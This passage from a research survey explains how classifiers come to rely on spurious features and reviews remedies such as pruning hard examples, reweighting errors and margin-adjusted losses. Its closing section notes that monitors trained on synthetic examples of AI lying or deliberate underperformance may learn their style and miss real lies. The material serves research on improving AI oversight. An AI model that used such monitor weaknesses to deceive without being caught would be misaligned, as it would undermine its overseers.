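The noise also limits what last-layer retraining can repair. If a network gives the core feature a small share, refitting the last layer must scale that feature up, which also amplifies whatever is left of the spurious feature. Ye and colleagues tested this on images that combine a core and a spurious picture, starting from a network pretrained on ImageNet. When the core feature was the noisier one, the network performed worse after last-layer retraining if it had first been trained on the skewed data than if only its last layer had been refitted.

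A penalty on large weights can make a model rely on a spurious feature even when that feature adds no information, because splitting the weight between two similar features lowers the sum of squared weights. Suppose the label equals the core feature, both features have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, and a linear regression adds 0.1 times the sum of squared weights to its squared error. The best weights are then 0.73 on the core feature and 0.23 on the spurious one. If the correlation is 0.5, the spurious weight drops to 0.05. Without the penalty, it is zero at either correlation.

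Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, analysed this effect for data with many inputs. They proved that the penalty with the lowest error on data like the training set always lies in a range where a stronger penalty increases reliance on the spurious feature. A developer who tunes the penalty on such data will therefore get a model that relies to some extent on the spurious feature.

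### A hundred difficult examples

The spurious features above appear throughout the data, but Mulchandani and Kim (2025), in *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning*, asked how few examples a network needs to learn one. They used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training photographs in ten classes, and added a vertical line to 100 photographs of one class, or 0.2% of the training set. At test time, they added the line to every photograph of another class and counted how many the network assigned to the first class.

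The result depended on which 100 photographs received the line. Mulchandani and Kim had first trained a network on the unaltered photographs for ten passes and scored each photograph by how far the network's predicted probabilities were from the correct answer. Since these photographs had no line, the score measured how hard the core feature was to learn. The final network misclassified almost none of the test photographs when they put the line on the 100 easiest photographs, and almost all of them when they put it on the 100 hardest. For photographs of intermediate difficulty, reliance on the line rose more than proportionally with the score.

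Even with the easy photographs, the network relied on the line early in training but stopped doing so in the second half. The researchers had also cut the step size tenfold at the halfway point, which may have contributed.

A variant of the worked example shows why difficulty matters. Suppose that only 100 examples contain the spurious feature and that every example has private noise. A core weight of 1 gives every ordinary example a margin of 1. If the core feature is at full strength in the 100 examples, they also have a margin of 1, and the classifier does not need the spurious feature. If the core feature is weaker there, the classifier must make up the shortfall, either by memorizing each example separately or by using the spurious feature, which raises the margin of all 100 examples with a single weight. With B = 3 and R = 10 as before, the combination with the smallest weight norm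 gets 90% of the shortfall from the spurious feature. With 11 such examples it would get about half, and with one example only 8%.

This variant does not explain why nearly every test photograph was misclassified, including those with a clear core feature. For that to happen, the core feature would have to indicate the wrong class in some of the 100 photographs, as it would in mislabelled or ambiguous ones. The hardest photographs probably include some of these.

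The same pattern appeared in MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the second sentence contradicts the first, follows from it, or does neither. Mulchandani and Kim removed all examples with negation words, then added "never" to the end of 100 contradictions among the 191,504 training examples. They tested the network on pairs from the other two classes with "never" added.

| Training examples with "never" added | Worst-group accuracy |
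|---|---|
| None | 67.4% |
| The 100 easiest contradictions | 55.2% |
| The 100 hardest contradictions | 1.0% |

Examples with easy core features still lowered accuracy by 12 points. These figures suggest that such examples contribute to the spurious correlation, though much less, whereas Mulchandani and Kim conclude that they do not contribute.

### Removing the examples that sustain the shortcut

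If a few difficult examples sustain a shortcut, removing them should weaken it. *Better than Balancing* had already tried this with data attribution, which estimates how much each training example influenced a model's predictions. Removing the examples that contributed most to the model's reliance on the shortcut made the retrained classifier less biased.

Mulchandani and Kim trained a network to tell men from women in CelebA photographs in which some of the men, but none of the women, wore glasses. Leaving out the hardest 10% of the men with glasses greatly improved accuracy on women with glasses, but leaving out up to 97% of them, starting with the easiest, made no difference. Photographs with glasses were spread evenly across all levels of difficulty in this task, so one could weaken the shortcut by removing the hardest photographs in each class, without knowing what the shortcut was.

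Removing the hardest examples does not work when the spurious feature is strong. A strong spurious feature makes majority examples easy even when their core features are hard, so the hardest examples are mostly counterexamples, which the network needs. For such datasets, Mulchandani and Kim used group labels and removed only the majority examples with the hardest core features. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.8% to 90.9% on Waterbirds and from 65.9% to 75.9% on MultiNLI. Average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 92.5% on Waterbirds and from 82.8% to 81.1% on MultiNLI. On Waterbirds they also balanced the two classes, which may account for part of the gain.

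Spurious examples have to be removed before training. *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (2022) trained networks for 70 passes on data containing a few such examples, then for another 70 passes without them. The networks relied on the spurious pattern about as much as before.

*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, by Fazla and Hashemi, presents a method for telling counterexamples from other difficult examples without group labels. The method first trains a network that gives extra weight to examples it already fits easily, so that it learns mainly the spurious feature. A second network then trains with the first one's predictions added to its own, which pushes it to learn what the first one missed. Each example is scored by its average loss during training, once for each network. Earlier work had shown that this average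 tracks how much a network has to memorize an example.

A high first score marks a likely counterexample, and the method keeps as many of these as it can. It fills the rest of the subset with majority examples chosen by the second score, which measures the difficulty of the core feature. For small subsets it samples evenly across difficulty levels, and for larger ones it takes the easiest examples. Fazla and Hashemi then trained an ordinary network on a tenth of the data and compared its worst-group accuracy with that of three alternatives.

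| Dataset | All the data | Random tenth | Random tenth with balanced groups | Tenth chosen by the two scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 81.2% | 62.2% | 92.7% | 91.9% |
| Coloured digits | 56.6% | 1.8% | 71.7% | 83.4% |
| MetaShift (photographs) | 73.2% | 66.0% | 70.1% | 79.4% |
| UrbanCars-B (photographs) | 66.0% | 51.1% | 84.0% | 84.3% |

On Waterbirds and UrbanCars-B, balancing the groups did as well as the two scores, so choosing majority examples by difficulty seems to add little there. However, balancing requires group labels, which the scores don't need. On the other two datasets, the scores did better than balancing, although the results of balancing on the digits varied widely between runs.

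Other ways of choosing a tenth of the data were much less reliable. Keeping the examples with the highest early training error, the kind of score Mulchandani and Kim used, gave 88.1% on Waterbirds but 28.5% on UrbanCars-B. *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness* (2025) compared five scores and five selection rules on ten datasets and likewise found that the effect on worst-group accuracy depended on the score, the rule and the size of the subset.

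The Waterbirds results also help separate the effect of the number of counterexamples from that of their fraction. The full training set has about 240 counterexamples, or 5% of the pictures. A random tenth of it keeps the fraction at 5% but has only about 24 counterexamples. Training on it lowered worst-group accuracy by 19 points, though some of that loss must come from having less data overall. The tenth chosen by the two scores could hold nearly all 240, which would make up half of the subset. Training on it raised worst-group accuracy by 11 points, even though it contained no new counterexamples. The minimum-norm example predicts only the first effect, because its formula doesn't include the size of the majority. One would expect the second from either kind of skew, since removing majority examples both raises the fraction of counterexamples and leaves fewer difficult pictures to fit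 with the core feature.

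## How the cost of errors changes which features are used

A developer who cannot collect more counterexamples can still penalize errors on them more heavily. In the bird example, all errors have counted equally so far. The developer could instead weight errors by class, for instance by penalizing the classifier more when it calls a landbird a waterbird, or by group, by penalizing every error on a counterexample more. Only weighting by group changes how strongly the background counts as evidence.

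### Costs by class and costs by group

Suppose that calling a landbird a waterbird costs c times as much as the opposite error. The rule with the lowest expected cost then predicts "waterbird" only when the odds of a waterbird are better than c to 1. If the background is water but the shape suggests a landbird, those odds are 19 to 9, or 2.11 to 1. Once c exceeds 2.11, the rule predicts "waterbird" only when both features indicate a waterbird, so the shape now affects the predicted class although no probability has changed. If c exceeds 171, the rule never predicts "waterbird", even when both features indicate one.

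Suppose instead that every counterexample's loss counts w times. The background matches the label in 950 of the 1,000 photographs and contradicts it in 50, so it multiplies the odds by 950/(50w), or 19/w. At w = 19 the background carries no information, and the best probabilities depend on the shape alone. The predicted class starts to follow the shape at a much lower weight, when 19/w drops below the shape's factor of 9, which also happens at w = 2.11.

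| Size of the cost (c or w) | Best rule with costs by class | Best rule with costs by group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2.11 | Follow the background | Follow the background |
| 2.11 to 171 | "Waterbird" only if both cues point to it | Follow the shape |
| Above 171 | Never "waterbird" | Follow the opposite of the background |

The thresholds are the same, but error rates by group differ greatly between the rules. With a class cost of 10, the error rate on landbirds over water drops from 100% to 10%, but waterbirds on land are still always misclassified because their background never indicates "waterbird", so worst-group error stays at 100%. With a group cost of 10, the error rate is 10% in every group.

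A developer can impose a class cost after training by changing the probability threshold for labeling a photograph "waterbird". Error management theory, covered in a later section, applies this reasoning to evolved detectors. The developer has to impose a group cost during training, because nobody knows at deployment which photographs are counterexamples. This usually requires labels for the spurious feature.

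Both kinds of cost are forms of importance weighting, which multiplies each example's loss by a chosen weight. The standard weight is the frequency of that kind of example in deployment divided by its frequency in training. If backgrounds are random in deployment, counterexamples get a weight of 50/5 = 10 and majority examples get 50/95 ≈ 0.53, a ratio of 19.

### Why training can cancel the costs

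These calculations assume that the classifier must make some errors and that training only determines which ones. An overparameterized network can fit every training example, including the blurred birds on the wrong background, and then there are no training errors left to penalize.

Error costs have less effect on the classifier as the margins grow. For an example with a large margin m, the logistic loss is about e^(−m). Multiplying it by a cost w gives e^(−(m − log w)), so a cost of 19 has the same effect as lowering the margin by log 19, or 2.94. Training compensates by making the margin about 2.94 larger. This roughly doubles a margin of 3 but increases a margin of 100 by only about 3%. Without regularization, the margins keep growing, and the classifier approaches the max-margin solution whatever the costs.

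In *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021) give a simpler argument that applies when costs are whole numbers. Counting an example three times is the same as adding two copies of it, and copies do not move the boundary that lies farthest from the examples.

Researchers saw the effect in experiments before they had proved it. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2019) trained image networks to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs of each. They weighted the two classes in ratios from 256:1 to 1:256 and tracked how many test images the networks labelled as dogs. The ratio strongly affected this number early in training, but after 1,000 passes through the data, most ratios no longer changed it.

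Networks trained with different ratios also agreed on 82% of test images, about as often as networks that differed only in their random starting values (78%). The 82% is somewhat inflated because Byrd and Lipton took a majority vote over nine runs at each ratio before comparing ratios, which removes some of the random disagreement.

The effect of error costs faded slowly. Developers usually fine-tune the language model BERT for three or four passes through the training data, but at the more extreme cost ratios its predictions took more than 100 passes to settle. Many networks in ordinary use have therefore not trained long enough for this effect to disappear.

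L2 regularization, which penalizes the sum of the squared network weights, restored some of the effect, but dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not. Byrd and Lipton suggest that the L2 penalty, unlike dropout, keeps the network away from the very large weights that produce a max-margin solution. The penalty limits the margins, so a shift of 3 or 5 remains significant. They also note that the effect of a given cost then depends on the strength of an unrelated penalty.

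Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, proved that for linear classifiers on separable data, error costs change how quickly gradient descent approaches the max-margin solution but not the solution itself. Their bound on the remaining difference shrinks only as 1/log t, where t is the number of steps, which fits the slow fading in the experiments. If part of the data is not separable, the costs permanently affect how the linear classifier handles that part.

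*Neural Networks of Outcome Weighted Learning for Individualized Treatment Rules* (2026) extends the first result to overparameterized networks whose output quadruples when all their weights double, such as two-layer ReLU networks. The costs don't change the max-margin problem, but if that problem has several solutions, the costs can influence which one training reaches.

Vo and Truong (2025) repeated the cats and dogs experiment in *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* and also found that the effect of class weights disappeared, in their case after about 230 passes through the training data. They then classified points in two crescents that no straight line can separate. The weights permanently moved the boundary of a logistic regression, which had to misclassify some points, but had no lasting effect on a small network that could fit them all.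 L2 regularization restored some of the weights' effect on balanced photographs, but made no difference when one class was much rarer than the other, the case in which developers would most want the weights to work.

### Upweighting in larger networks

Byrd and Lipton varied the weight given to errors in each class, using data with no deliberate spurious feature. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) weighted errors by group instead in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*. They divided each example's loss by its group's share of the training data, so that all four groups counted equally, and then varied model size.

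On CelebA, where the task was to recognize blond hair, the narrowest network misclassified 12.4% of the training examples and 25.6% of the test examples in its worst group. As the network got wider, training error fell to zero, but worst-group test error rose to more than 60%.

The Waterbirds models were logistic regressions fitted to up to 10,000 random ReLU features, computed from a fixed pretrained network's output for each photograph. The lowest worst-group error was 26.6%, reached with 90 random features. Worst-group error was never below 42.4% among models large enough to fit all the training examples, but average error fell with model size on both datasets.

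Without upweighting, models had high worst-group error at every size, above 50% on CelebA and around 44% on Waterbirds. Upweighting helped small models a lot but large ones hardly at all, as expected if large models approach the same solution with or without it.

To study why models rely on the spurious feature once upweighting stops working, Sagawa and colleagues generated 3,000 artificial examples, 90% of them in the majority groups, with core features much noisier than the spurious ones. The best small model had a worst-group error of 28.5%, while the large models' worst-group error levelled off at around 55%. Large models did best when the researchers replaced the spurious features with noise or made the majority and minority groups the same size. The harm from using a large model grew with the majority's share of the examples and with the amount of noise in the core features relative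 to the spurious ones.

Their explanation is that, among the solutions that fit all the data, training favours those that memorize fewer examples. A model that uses the spurious feature has to memorize the counterexamples. A model that uses a noisy core feature has to memorize every example where the noise hides the correct label, and their number grows with the size of the whole dataset. This differs from the minimum-norm example in the previous section, where the core feature had no noise and the size of the majority did not matter.

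They proved a version of this for linear models with many noise inputs. Under their conditions, the max-margin classifier has a worst-group error of at least two thirds, whereas upweighting gives an error below one quarter if there are no noise inputs to use for memorization. The theorem requires at least 2,000 majority examples for every counterexample, which is extreme. It also requires the spurious feature to be much less noisy than the core feature, so it does not cover a core feature that is reliable but hard to extract.

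### Why discarding data worked

If memorization is the obstacle, a developer can change how much memorization each feature requires. Sagawa and colleagues did this by subsampling, or randomly discarding examples from the larger groups until every group is the same size as the smallest. The bird example shows how this differs from upweighting.

| Training set | Photographs to memorize when using the background | Photographs to memorize when using the shape |
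|---|---|---|
| All 1,000, with or without upweighting | 50 | 100 |
| 100, with 25 from each group | 50 | 10 |

Upweighting doesn't change how many photographs the classifier must memorize when it relies on either feature. Subsampling removes 900 majority photographs, about 90 of which had a misleading shape, so relying on shape now requires less memorization than relying on the other feature. This comparison is crude because some photographs may be harder to memorize than others, and a classifier can also use a mix of the two features.

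Subsampling reversed the effect of model size, so larger models had lower worst-group error. A large network trained on a 3.4% subsample of CelebA had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best small network trained with upweighting on all the data. Their average errors were 11.1% and 11.3%, both more than double the 4.6% of a large network trained on all the data without upweighting.

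The large upweighted models also had substantially lower worst-group error, but higher average error, when L2 regularization was strong enough to stop them from fitting every training example. Vo and Truong may have seen no benefit from L2 regularization on unbalanced data because their penalty was a hundred times weaker, although penalties on different networks are hard to compare.

### Losses that preserve the costs

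Wang and colleagues attribute the failure of importance weighting to the shape of the loss function rather than the size of the network. Because the logistic loss falls exponentially with the margin m, multiplying an example's loss by its error cost w is like shifting its margin by a fixed amount, which becomes negligible as margins grow. They propose a loss that falls as a power of the margin, such as 1/m. With that loss, gradient descent on separable data approaches the direction that minimizes the sum of w/m over the examples, so the costs still affect the classifier in the limit.

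However, the margin depends only weakly on the cost. If the examples do not interact, minimizing that sum makes each margin proportional to the cube root of its cost, so multiplying the cost by 19 makes the margin only 2.7 times as large. Making the margin 19 times as large requires multiplying the cost by 19³, or 6,859. This agrees with their theorem for two classes of unequal size, which uses costs close to the cube of the imbalance. With those costs, the test error approaches zero as the data grow, while the max-margin classifier's error stays at 1/8 or more. In their experiments, neural networks trained with the new loss were up to 9% more accurate than those trained with weighted cross-entropy.

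A more direct remedy is to multiply each group's margin inside the loss by its own factor Δ. Behnia, Wang and Thrampoulidis (2022) analysed this loss in *On how to avoid exacerbating spurious correlations when models are overparameterized*. A group with a small Δ needs a proportionally larger margin to reach the same loss, however large the margins become. They set Δ close to each group's share of the data. In the bird example, those shares are 0.95 for the majority and 0.05 for the counterexamples, so the counterexamples end up with margins 19 times as large.

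The ratio of 19 is easiest to explain in the very high-dimensional data that they study. There, each example's private noise supplies almost all of its margin, so the classifier is roughly a sum of the training examples, each multiplied by its label and by the margin it must reach. Majority examples add to the weight on the background and counterexamples subtract from it. With equal margins, there are 950 additions and 50 subtractions of the same size. If the counterexamples must reach a margin 19 times as large, each subtraction is 19 times as large too, so the total cancels and the background gets no weight.

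Behnia and colleagues proved that worst-group error can approach zero with this loss, even when counterexamples are extremely rare, if the spurious feature is no stronger than the core feature. A loss that adds a constant for each group instead of multiplying can still fail, for the same reason that ordinary error costs do.

The larger margins reduce accuracy on the majority. Lai and Muthukumar (2024), in *Sharp analysis of out-of-distribution error*, derived upper and lower bounds on each group's error, and this error falls exponentially as a signal-to-noise term grows. When the core and spurious features are equally strong, giving the 50 counterexamples 19 times the margin multiplies this term by 19 for the minority and divides it by 19 for the majority. To reach the larger margins, the classifier has to amplify the noise specific to those 50 photographs, and this makes its predictions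 on all new photographs noisier.

### Class balancing in fine-tuned networks

Most developers now fine-tune pretrained networks, and many have class labels but no group labels. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (LaBonte, Hill and colleagues, 2024) compares three ways of balancing the classes in this setting: weighting errors on the rarer class more heavily, drawing its examples more often, and discarding examples of the other class. On CelebA and on CivilComments, a set of online comments labelled as toxic or not, the first two methods at first raised worst-group accuracy, but with long training it collapsed until it was no better than without balancing. The researchers attribute this to overfitting on the minority group within the rarer class.

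Discarding examples from the common class to balance the classes worked well on CelebA but reduced worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, because the method balances classes instead of groups. In CelebA, the small group is blond men, who belong to the rarer class, so discarding people with other hair colours raises their share. In Waterbirds, the common class also contains a small group, landbirds on water, and balancing the classes removes more than two thirds of it. A compromise did best on Waterbirds and CivilComments: discarding only enough of the common class to reach a ratio such as 2:1 or 3:1, then sampling the remaining examples so that each batch contains equal numbers from each class.

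These experiments also limit the claim that larger networks rely more on spurious features. LaBonte and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained models with between 3.4 million and 101 million parameters. With suitable balancing, worst-group accuracy generally rose with size, by up to 12 percentage points among models that fit all their training data. With unsuitable or no balancing, it stayed flat or fell. Sagawa and colleagues, by contrast, trained their CelebA networks from scratch. Pretraining probably makes the core feature easier to extract, so a network that uses it has less left to memorize, but LaBonte and colleagues did not test this explanation.

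### Charging for errors under attack

A developer can also penalize errors that the network would make if an adversary altered its input. Adversarial training does this by finding the small change to each training image that most increases the loss, then training the network on the altered image. Spurious features can still withstand such attacks, because small changes can hardly disguise something like a lake in the background.

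*Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) shows that adversarial training can increase reliance on spurious features. In a linear model, an adversary who can change the input by a Euclidean distance of ε can shift the output by up to ε times the length of the weight vector. This maximum shift is ε if the model puts a weight of 1 on a single core feature, but only about 0.71ε if it puts 0.5 on that feature and 0.5 on a correlated spurious one. Adversarial training therefore favors using both features, even if the spurious one adds no information about the label.

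The result depends on how the adversary's changes are limited. If the limit applies to each input separately, the adversary can shift the output by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, and splitting the weight equally doesn't reduce that shift. The model then benefits from the spurious feature only if that feature has a larger scale. A spurious feature three times as large needs only a third of the weight to have the same effect on the output, so an adversary who changes it can shift the output only a third as much.

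Moayeri and colleagues tested 20 adversarially trained networks, ten for each kind of limit. They pasted objects from ImageNet onto backgrounds from either the same category or a random one, and measured how much accuracy dropped with the random backgrounds. With the limit on total length, nine of the ten networks lost more accuracy than networks with standard training. The relative drop was 18.9% for one of them, compared with 9.7% for its standard counterpart. With the limit on each input, only five of the ten lost more. On Waterbirds, the gap between majority and minority accuracy was larger than with standard training in all ten networks with the limit on total length, and in six of the ten with the limit on each input. The experiments support the theory well for limits on total length, but show little sign of a general effect for limits on each input.

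The researchers also tinted CIFAR-10 images so that colour predicted the label. Networks trained with a more predictive tint were more accurate under attack, as long as the test images had the same tints. A developer who judged these networks only by their resistance to attack would therefore have preferred the ones trained with the stronger spurious correlation.

### When costs do select features

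A cost on errors can make a classifier use the core feature instead of a spurious one only if it falls on the groups where the two features disagree and still affects the solution when training ends. The second condition holds if training stops early or the model cannot fit all the data. Otherwise, the cost has to change the margins, as in the loss that Behnia and colleagues analysed.

The gradient starvation sketch shows why weighting some errors more heavily can help early in training. Normally, learning the background removes most of the core feature's training signal. But if errors on counterexamples count 19 times as much, the background no longer correlates with the weighted labels, so training doesn't initially push the network to learn it, and the core feature keeps its full signal.

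*Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2026) reports a similar change in timing, though for rare classes instead of a spurious feature. A small network was trained on four kinds of handwritten digit, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. With the ordinary loss, it could tell the common digits apart by step 40 but the rare ones only by step 183. When errors were weighted in inverse proportion to class size, it learned all the distinctions by about step 70. In the paper's simplified model, weighting errors in inverse proportion to the square root of class size makes the network learn every distinction at about the same speed, but the final solution is the same with or without the weighting. The benefit therefore depends on when training stops, and choosing that point well requires a way to measure accuracy on the rare examples.

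Models that cannot fit all the data do not have this problem. Last-layer retraining is often such a case, because it fits relatively few weights. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, calculated the best cost for a linear classifier with d inputs, trained with squared error on n examples from two bell-shaped clusters. If the rarer class makes up a share π of the data, the cost that equalizes the two error rates is

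(1 − π)/π + ((1 − π)/π − 1) × δ/(2π − δ), where δ = d/n.

The first term is the ratio of the class sizes, which is the usual choice of cost. The second corrects for the limited amount of data. If π and δ are both 0.2, the usual choice is 4 but the best cost is 7. With the cluster separation from Stromberg and colleagues' illustration, their formulas give an error rate on the rarer class of 9.4% when errors on both classes count equally, 9.1% after discarding data to balance the classes, and 5.5% with a cost of 7. Upweighting can therefore be much better than discarding data when a model cannot fit all its training data, whereas Sagawa and colleagues found the opposite in large networks.

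The formula applies only if δ is less than 2π, that is, if d is less than twice the number of examples in the rarer class. A last layer with 512 inputs would need more than 256 such examples. With fewer, the rarer class has a higher error rate however heavily the developer weights it. Stromberg and colleagues derived this for classes, but note that their framework also covers costs by group. Waterbirds has only 56 training photographs of waterbirds on land, so if a developer retrains a last layer of that size on a similar number of counterexamples, upweighting alone may well fail to equalize the error rates.

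## Which features win in classifiers built on language models

Developers today usually build text classifiers from a language model, a network already trained to predict words in a huge amount of text. Such a model encodes most of the features the classifier could use, such as a passage's topic, tone and grammar. Fine-tuning on labelled examples can teach it new features, but more often it mainly determines which existing features affect the answer. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (2026) treats learning new features and reusing existing ones as separate cases.

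*Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) starts from a puzzling example in which BERT relies on the worse of two features it encodes. When developers fine-tune BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another, it labels "the judge followed the lawyer" as following from "the lawyer followed the judge", because the two sentences share all their words. In the training data, shared words indicated the right label 90% of the time. But BERT also encodes a better feature, who followed whom, which a simple classifier can identify from BERT's internal activity with more than 90% accuracy.

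### Ease of extraction after pretraining

Lovering and colleagues proposed that two quantities predict which feature a fine-tuned model uses. One is how easily a classifier can extract each feature from the pretrained model. The other is the share of training examples that contain the spurious feature without the core one. They measured ease of extraction by description length, the number of bits needed to send a feature's labels to someone who keeps training a classifier on the labels received so far. This number is small when the classifier learns the feature from a few examples.

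The researchers first tested the idea without pretraining, on a small network that classified lists of ten numbers. The spurious feature was the presence of a 2. When the core feature was the presence of a 1, with a description length of about 290 bits, the network made no errors once 0.1% of the training lists contained a 2 without a 1. When the core feature was that the first and last numbers matched, with a description length of about 398,000 bits, the network still relied on the 2 even when many training lists contained a 2 but had different first and last numbers. The researchers then fine-tuned language models on 20 sets of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. The models again needed fewer counterexamples when the core feature was easier to extract.

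The pattern also holds in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from a score for its output instead of a label. Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, trained GPT-2 to continue film reviews, rewarding positive text if the prompt contained the core feature and negative text otherwise. In three tasks with progressively harder core features, 1%, 5% and 50% of the prompts had to be counterexamples before the spurious feature stopped misleading the model. These figures exclude training runs that failed to converge.

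Pretraining can make a classifier rely more on some features and less on others. *ModelDiff* (2022) compared image networks that classified landbirds and waterbirds with and without pretraining on ImageNet. A small yellow square made the networks trained from scratch 12 percentage points more confident that the bird was a landbird, but made the pretrained ones slightly less confident. A human face in the background raised the pretrained networks' confidence by up to 4 points and had no significant effect on the networks trained from scratch. Pretraining can also make useful features harder to use. Hermann and Lampinen found that training suppresses features the network does not need for its current task, although a classifier can often still partly decode them.

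### A rating for each feature

A 2026 forum post reported an informal study that measured the competition between features on a much larger scale. In one of its training sets, every passage in class X was in Spanish and both discussed and contained code, while every passage in class Y was English prose. Language and code content therefore each predicted the label perfectly. The researcher then tested the classifier on Spanish prose and English passages with code, where the two features predicted different labels, and it classified them by language.

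The study covered 37 features with two values each. Some were stylistic, such as jargon or emotional tone, and some were mechanical, such as all capital letters or a single planted word. Others concerned conduct, such as whether a passage contained a false claim or a reply went along with a user's mistake. Of the 666 possible pairs, 663 gave workable sets of passages. The researcher trained on each pair in both orientations (for example, Spanish with code, then Spanish with prose), for a total of 1,326 contests. Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model, wrote most of the passages, using the same pool of topics for both classes. A second model checked both features in each passage.

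The main experiments built classifiers from Qwen3-1.7B, an open language model with 1.7 billion parameters, in two ways. The first was fine-tuning, which adjusted all the model's weights so that it answered X or Y. The second was a linear probe, which left the model unchanged and classified each passage using the model's internal activity, averaged over all the passage's tokens (words and pieces of words).

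The result of a contest is the average log-odds, over the two kinds of mixed passage, in favour of the class that the first feature indicates. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, and their unit is the nat. Each extra nat multiplies the odds by about 2.72, so a result of 5 nats means odds of roughly 148 to 1. The researcher gave each feature f a number s, its feature strength, chosen so that

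result of f against g ≈ s(f) − s(g).

Each feature has one rating, as a chess player does, and the difference between two ratings predicts which feature wins. To test the ratings, the researcher fitted them to all pairs but one and predicted the remaining pair. The ratings correctly predicted the winner in 92.4% of pairs for fine-tuning and 96.5% for probes. When one feature beat a second and the second beat a third, the first beat the third 98.4% of the time for fine-tuning and 99.7% for probes, compared with 50% if results were random.

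The order of the features was similar in four other models, which came from three families and had up to 32 billion parameters. On a scale where 1 means an identical order, the agreement with Qwen3-1.7B was 0.98–0.99 for probes and 0.82–0.92 for fine-tuning.

### Why a probe follows the larger difference

For probes, a calculation explains both the ratings and their consistency. Suppose a passage's average activity is b ± u ± v, where b is a baseline, the vector u is added for Spanish and subtracted for English, and the vector v is added if the passage contains code and subtracted if it does not. The mean difference between Spanish and English passages is then 2u.

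The two training classes have average activity b + u + v and b − u − v. The study's probe had a strong penalty on large weights, which keeps all the margins small, so every example contributes about equally to the gradient. The probe's weights therefore point from one class average towards the other, along u + v. Measured from the midpoint b, the score of a Spanish prose passage is

(u − v) · (u + v) = |u|² − |v|²,

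because the cross terms cancel. English code gets the same score with the opposite sign. If u is longer than v, the probe classifies both kinds of passage by language, and if v is longer, it classifies both by the presence of code.

A feature's strength is thus proportional to the squared length of its mean difference. If three features have vectors of lengths 3, 2 and 1, their strengths are 9, 4 and 1. The first beats the second by 5, the second beats the third by 3, and the first beats the third by 8. Reversing the pairing in the training data does not change the outcome either. If Spanish goes with prose in training, the weights point along u − v, and the score of a Spanish code passage is again |u|² − |v|².

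This seems to conflict with Hermann and colleagues' finding that linear models have almost no bias towards amplified features. In their data, the two features disagreed often enough to determine the best weights. When two features always agree, many weightings fit the data equally well, and the penalty on large weights favours those that use the feature with the larger difference in activity.

The differences in activity predicted the probes' ratings well, even for odd features such as a planted string of random characters. The differences predicted the fine-tuning ratings much less well, and the two sets of ratings agreed only moderately (0.63 on the same scale). Planted words and strings were far stronger under fine-tuning than expected from their effect on the average activity.

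Dilution may be part of the reason. If a planted word changed the activity at only one token out of 200, averaging would make the difference 200 times smaller and the strength 40,000 times smaller. A fine-tuned model can avoid this by learning to attend to that one token when it answers. Consistent with this, differences in activity at the final token, where the model is about to answer, tracked the fine-tuning ratings better (0.85) than differences in the passage average did (0.63). The researcher could not establish the cause.

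For some fine-tuned classifiers, the feature learned also depended on how the two features' values were matched. The model learned mood when confident passages were happy and hedged ones sad, but it learned confidence when the moods were swapped. A single rating per feature cannot explain this reversal, and the researcher found no reliable way to predict which pairs of features would show it.

### Helping the weaker feature

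If the intended feature is the weaker one, a developer can try naming it in the prompt, for example by telling the model to classify passages by how many specific figures they contain and to ignore everything else. Prompts like this made fine-tuned classifiers rely more on the named feature in the large majority of cases. Classifiers relied less on some of the strongest features when prompts named them, perhaps because they already relied on those features almost as much as they could.

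Naming the feature in the instruction hardly affected the probes. Although the instruction came before the passage and could have influenced how the model represented it, the activations at the passage's tokens barely changed. The instruction evidently affects how the model uses its representation of the passage when it answers, and a probe on the average activation over the passage doesn't capture that step.

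Making the weaker feature more intense had a similarly uneven effect, moving fine-tuned classifiers by 3.7 nats on average across features and probes by only 0.22. For lying, the researcher replaced ordinary falsehoods with passages in which every sentence was absurd, such as an account of tides driven by clockwork engines under the Atlantic. Greater intensity reversed 58% of the closest fine-tuning contests but only one of 663 probe contests. If the calculation above is right, the probe result means more blatant examples barely increase the difference in average activity.

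Counterexamples helped both kinds of classifier, and the benefit depended on their number rather than their fraction of the training set, as in the minimum-norm example. Lovering and colleagues' experiments could not have separated the effects of number and fraction, because they kept the size of the training set nearly constant.

The researcher also tried adding a third group of passages. If code is the intended feature, for instance, the classifier trains on Spanish code, English prose and Spanish prose, with both kinds of prose in the same class. It is then tested on English code. The extra group moved nearly every classifier 10 to 20 nats towards the intended feature, which was enough to make the classifier follow that feature in 69% of cases. It consistently failed when the other feature was stronger by more than about 12.7 nats, or odds of about 330,000 to 1.

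A third group cannot guarantee success, because the rule "X only if the passage is both Spanish and code" fits all three groups and still misclassifies English code. Lovering and colleagues used data with the same three-group form. Their small networks eventually recognized even the difficult core features when the spurious feature was also present, but not when it was absent.

### Lying and sycophancy rank near the bottom

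The strongest features included the language of the passage and leetspeak, which replaces letters with digits throughout. The weakest included lying, harmful advice, sycophancy (here, going along with a user's false claim) and a writer's references to being an AI. Most failures of the third group involved weak features like these.

Developers who train classifiers to monitor language models have few real examples of a model lying or deliberately underperforming, so they may have to generate artificial ones. If these also differ from the honest examples in tone or format, the classifier will probably learn that difference instead and miss real lies written in an ordinary style.

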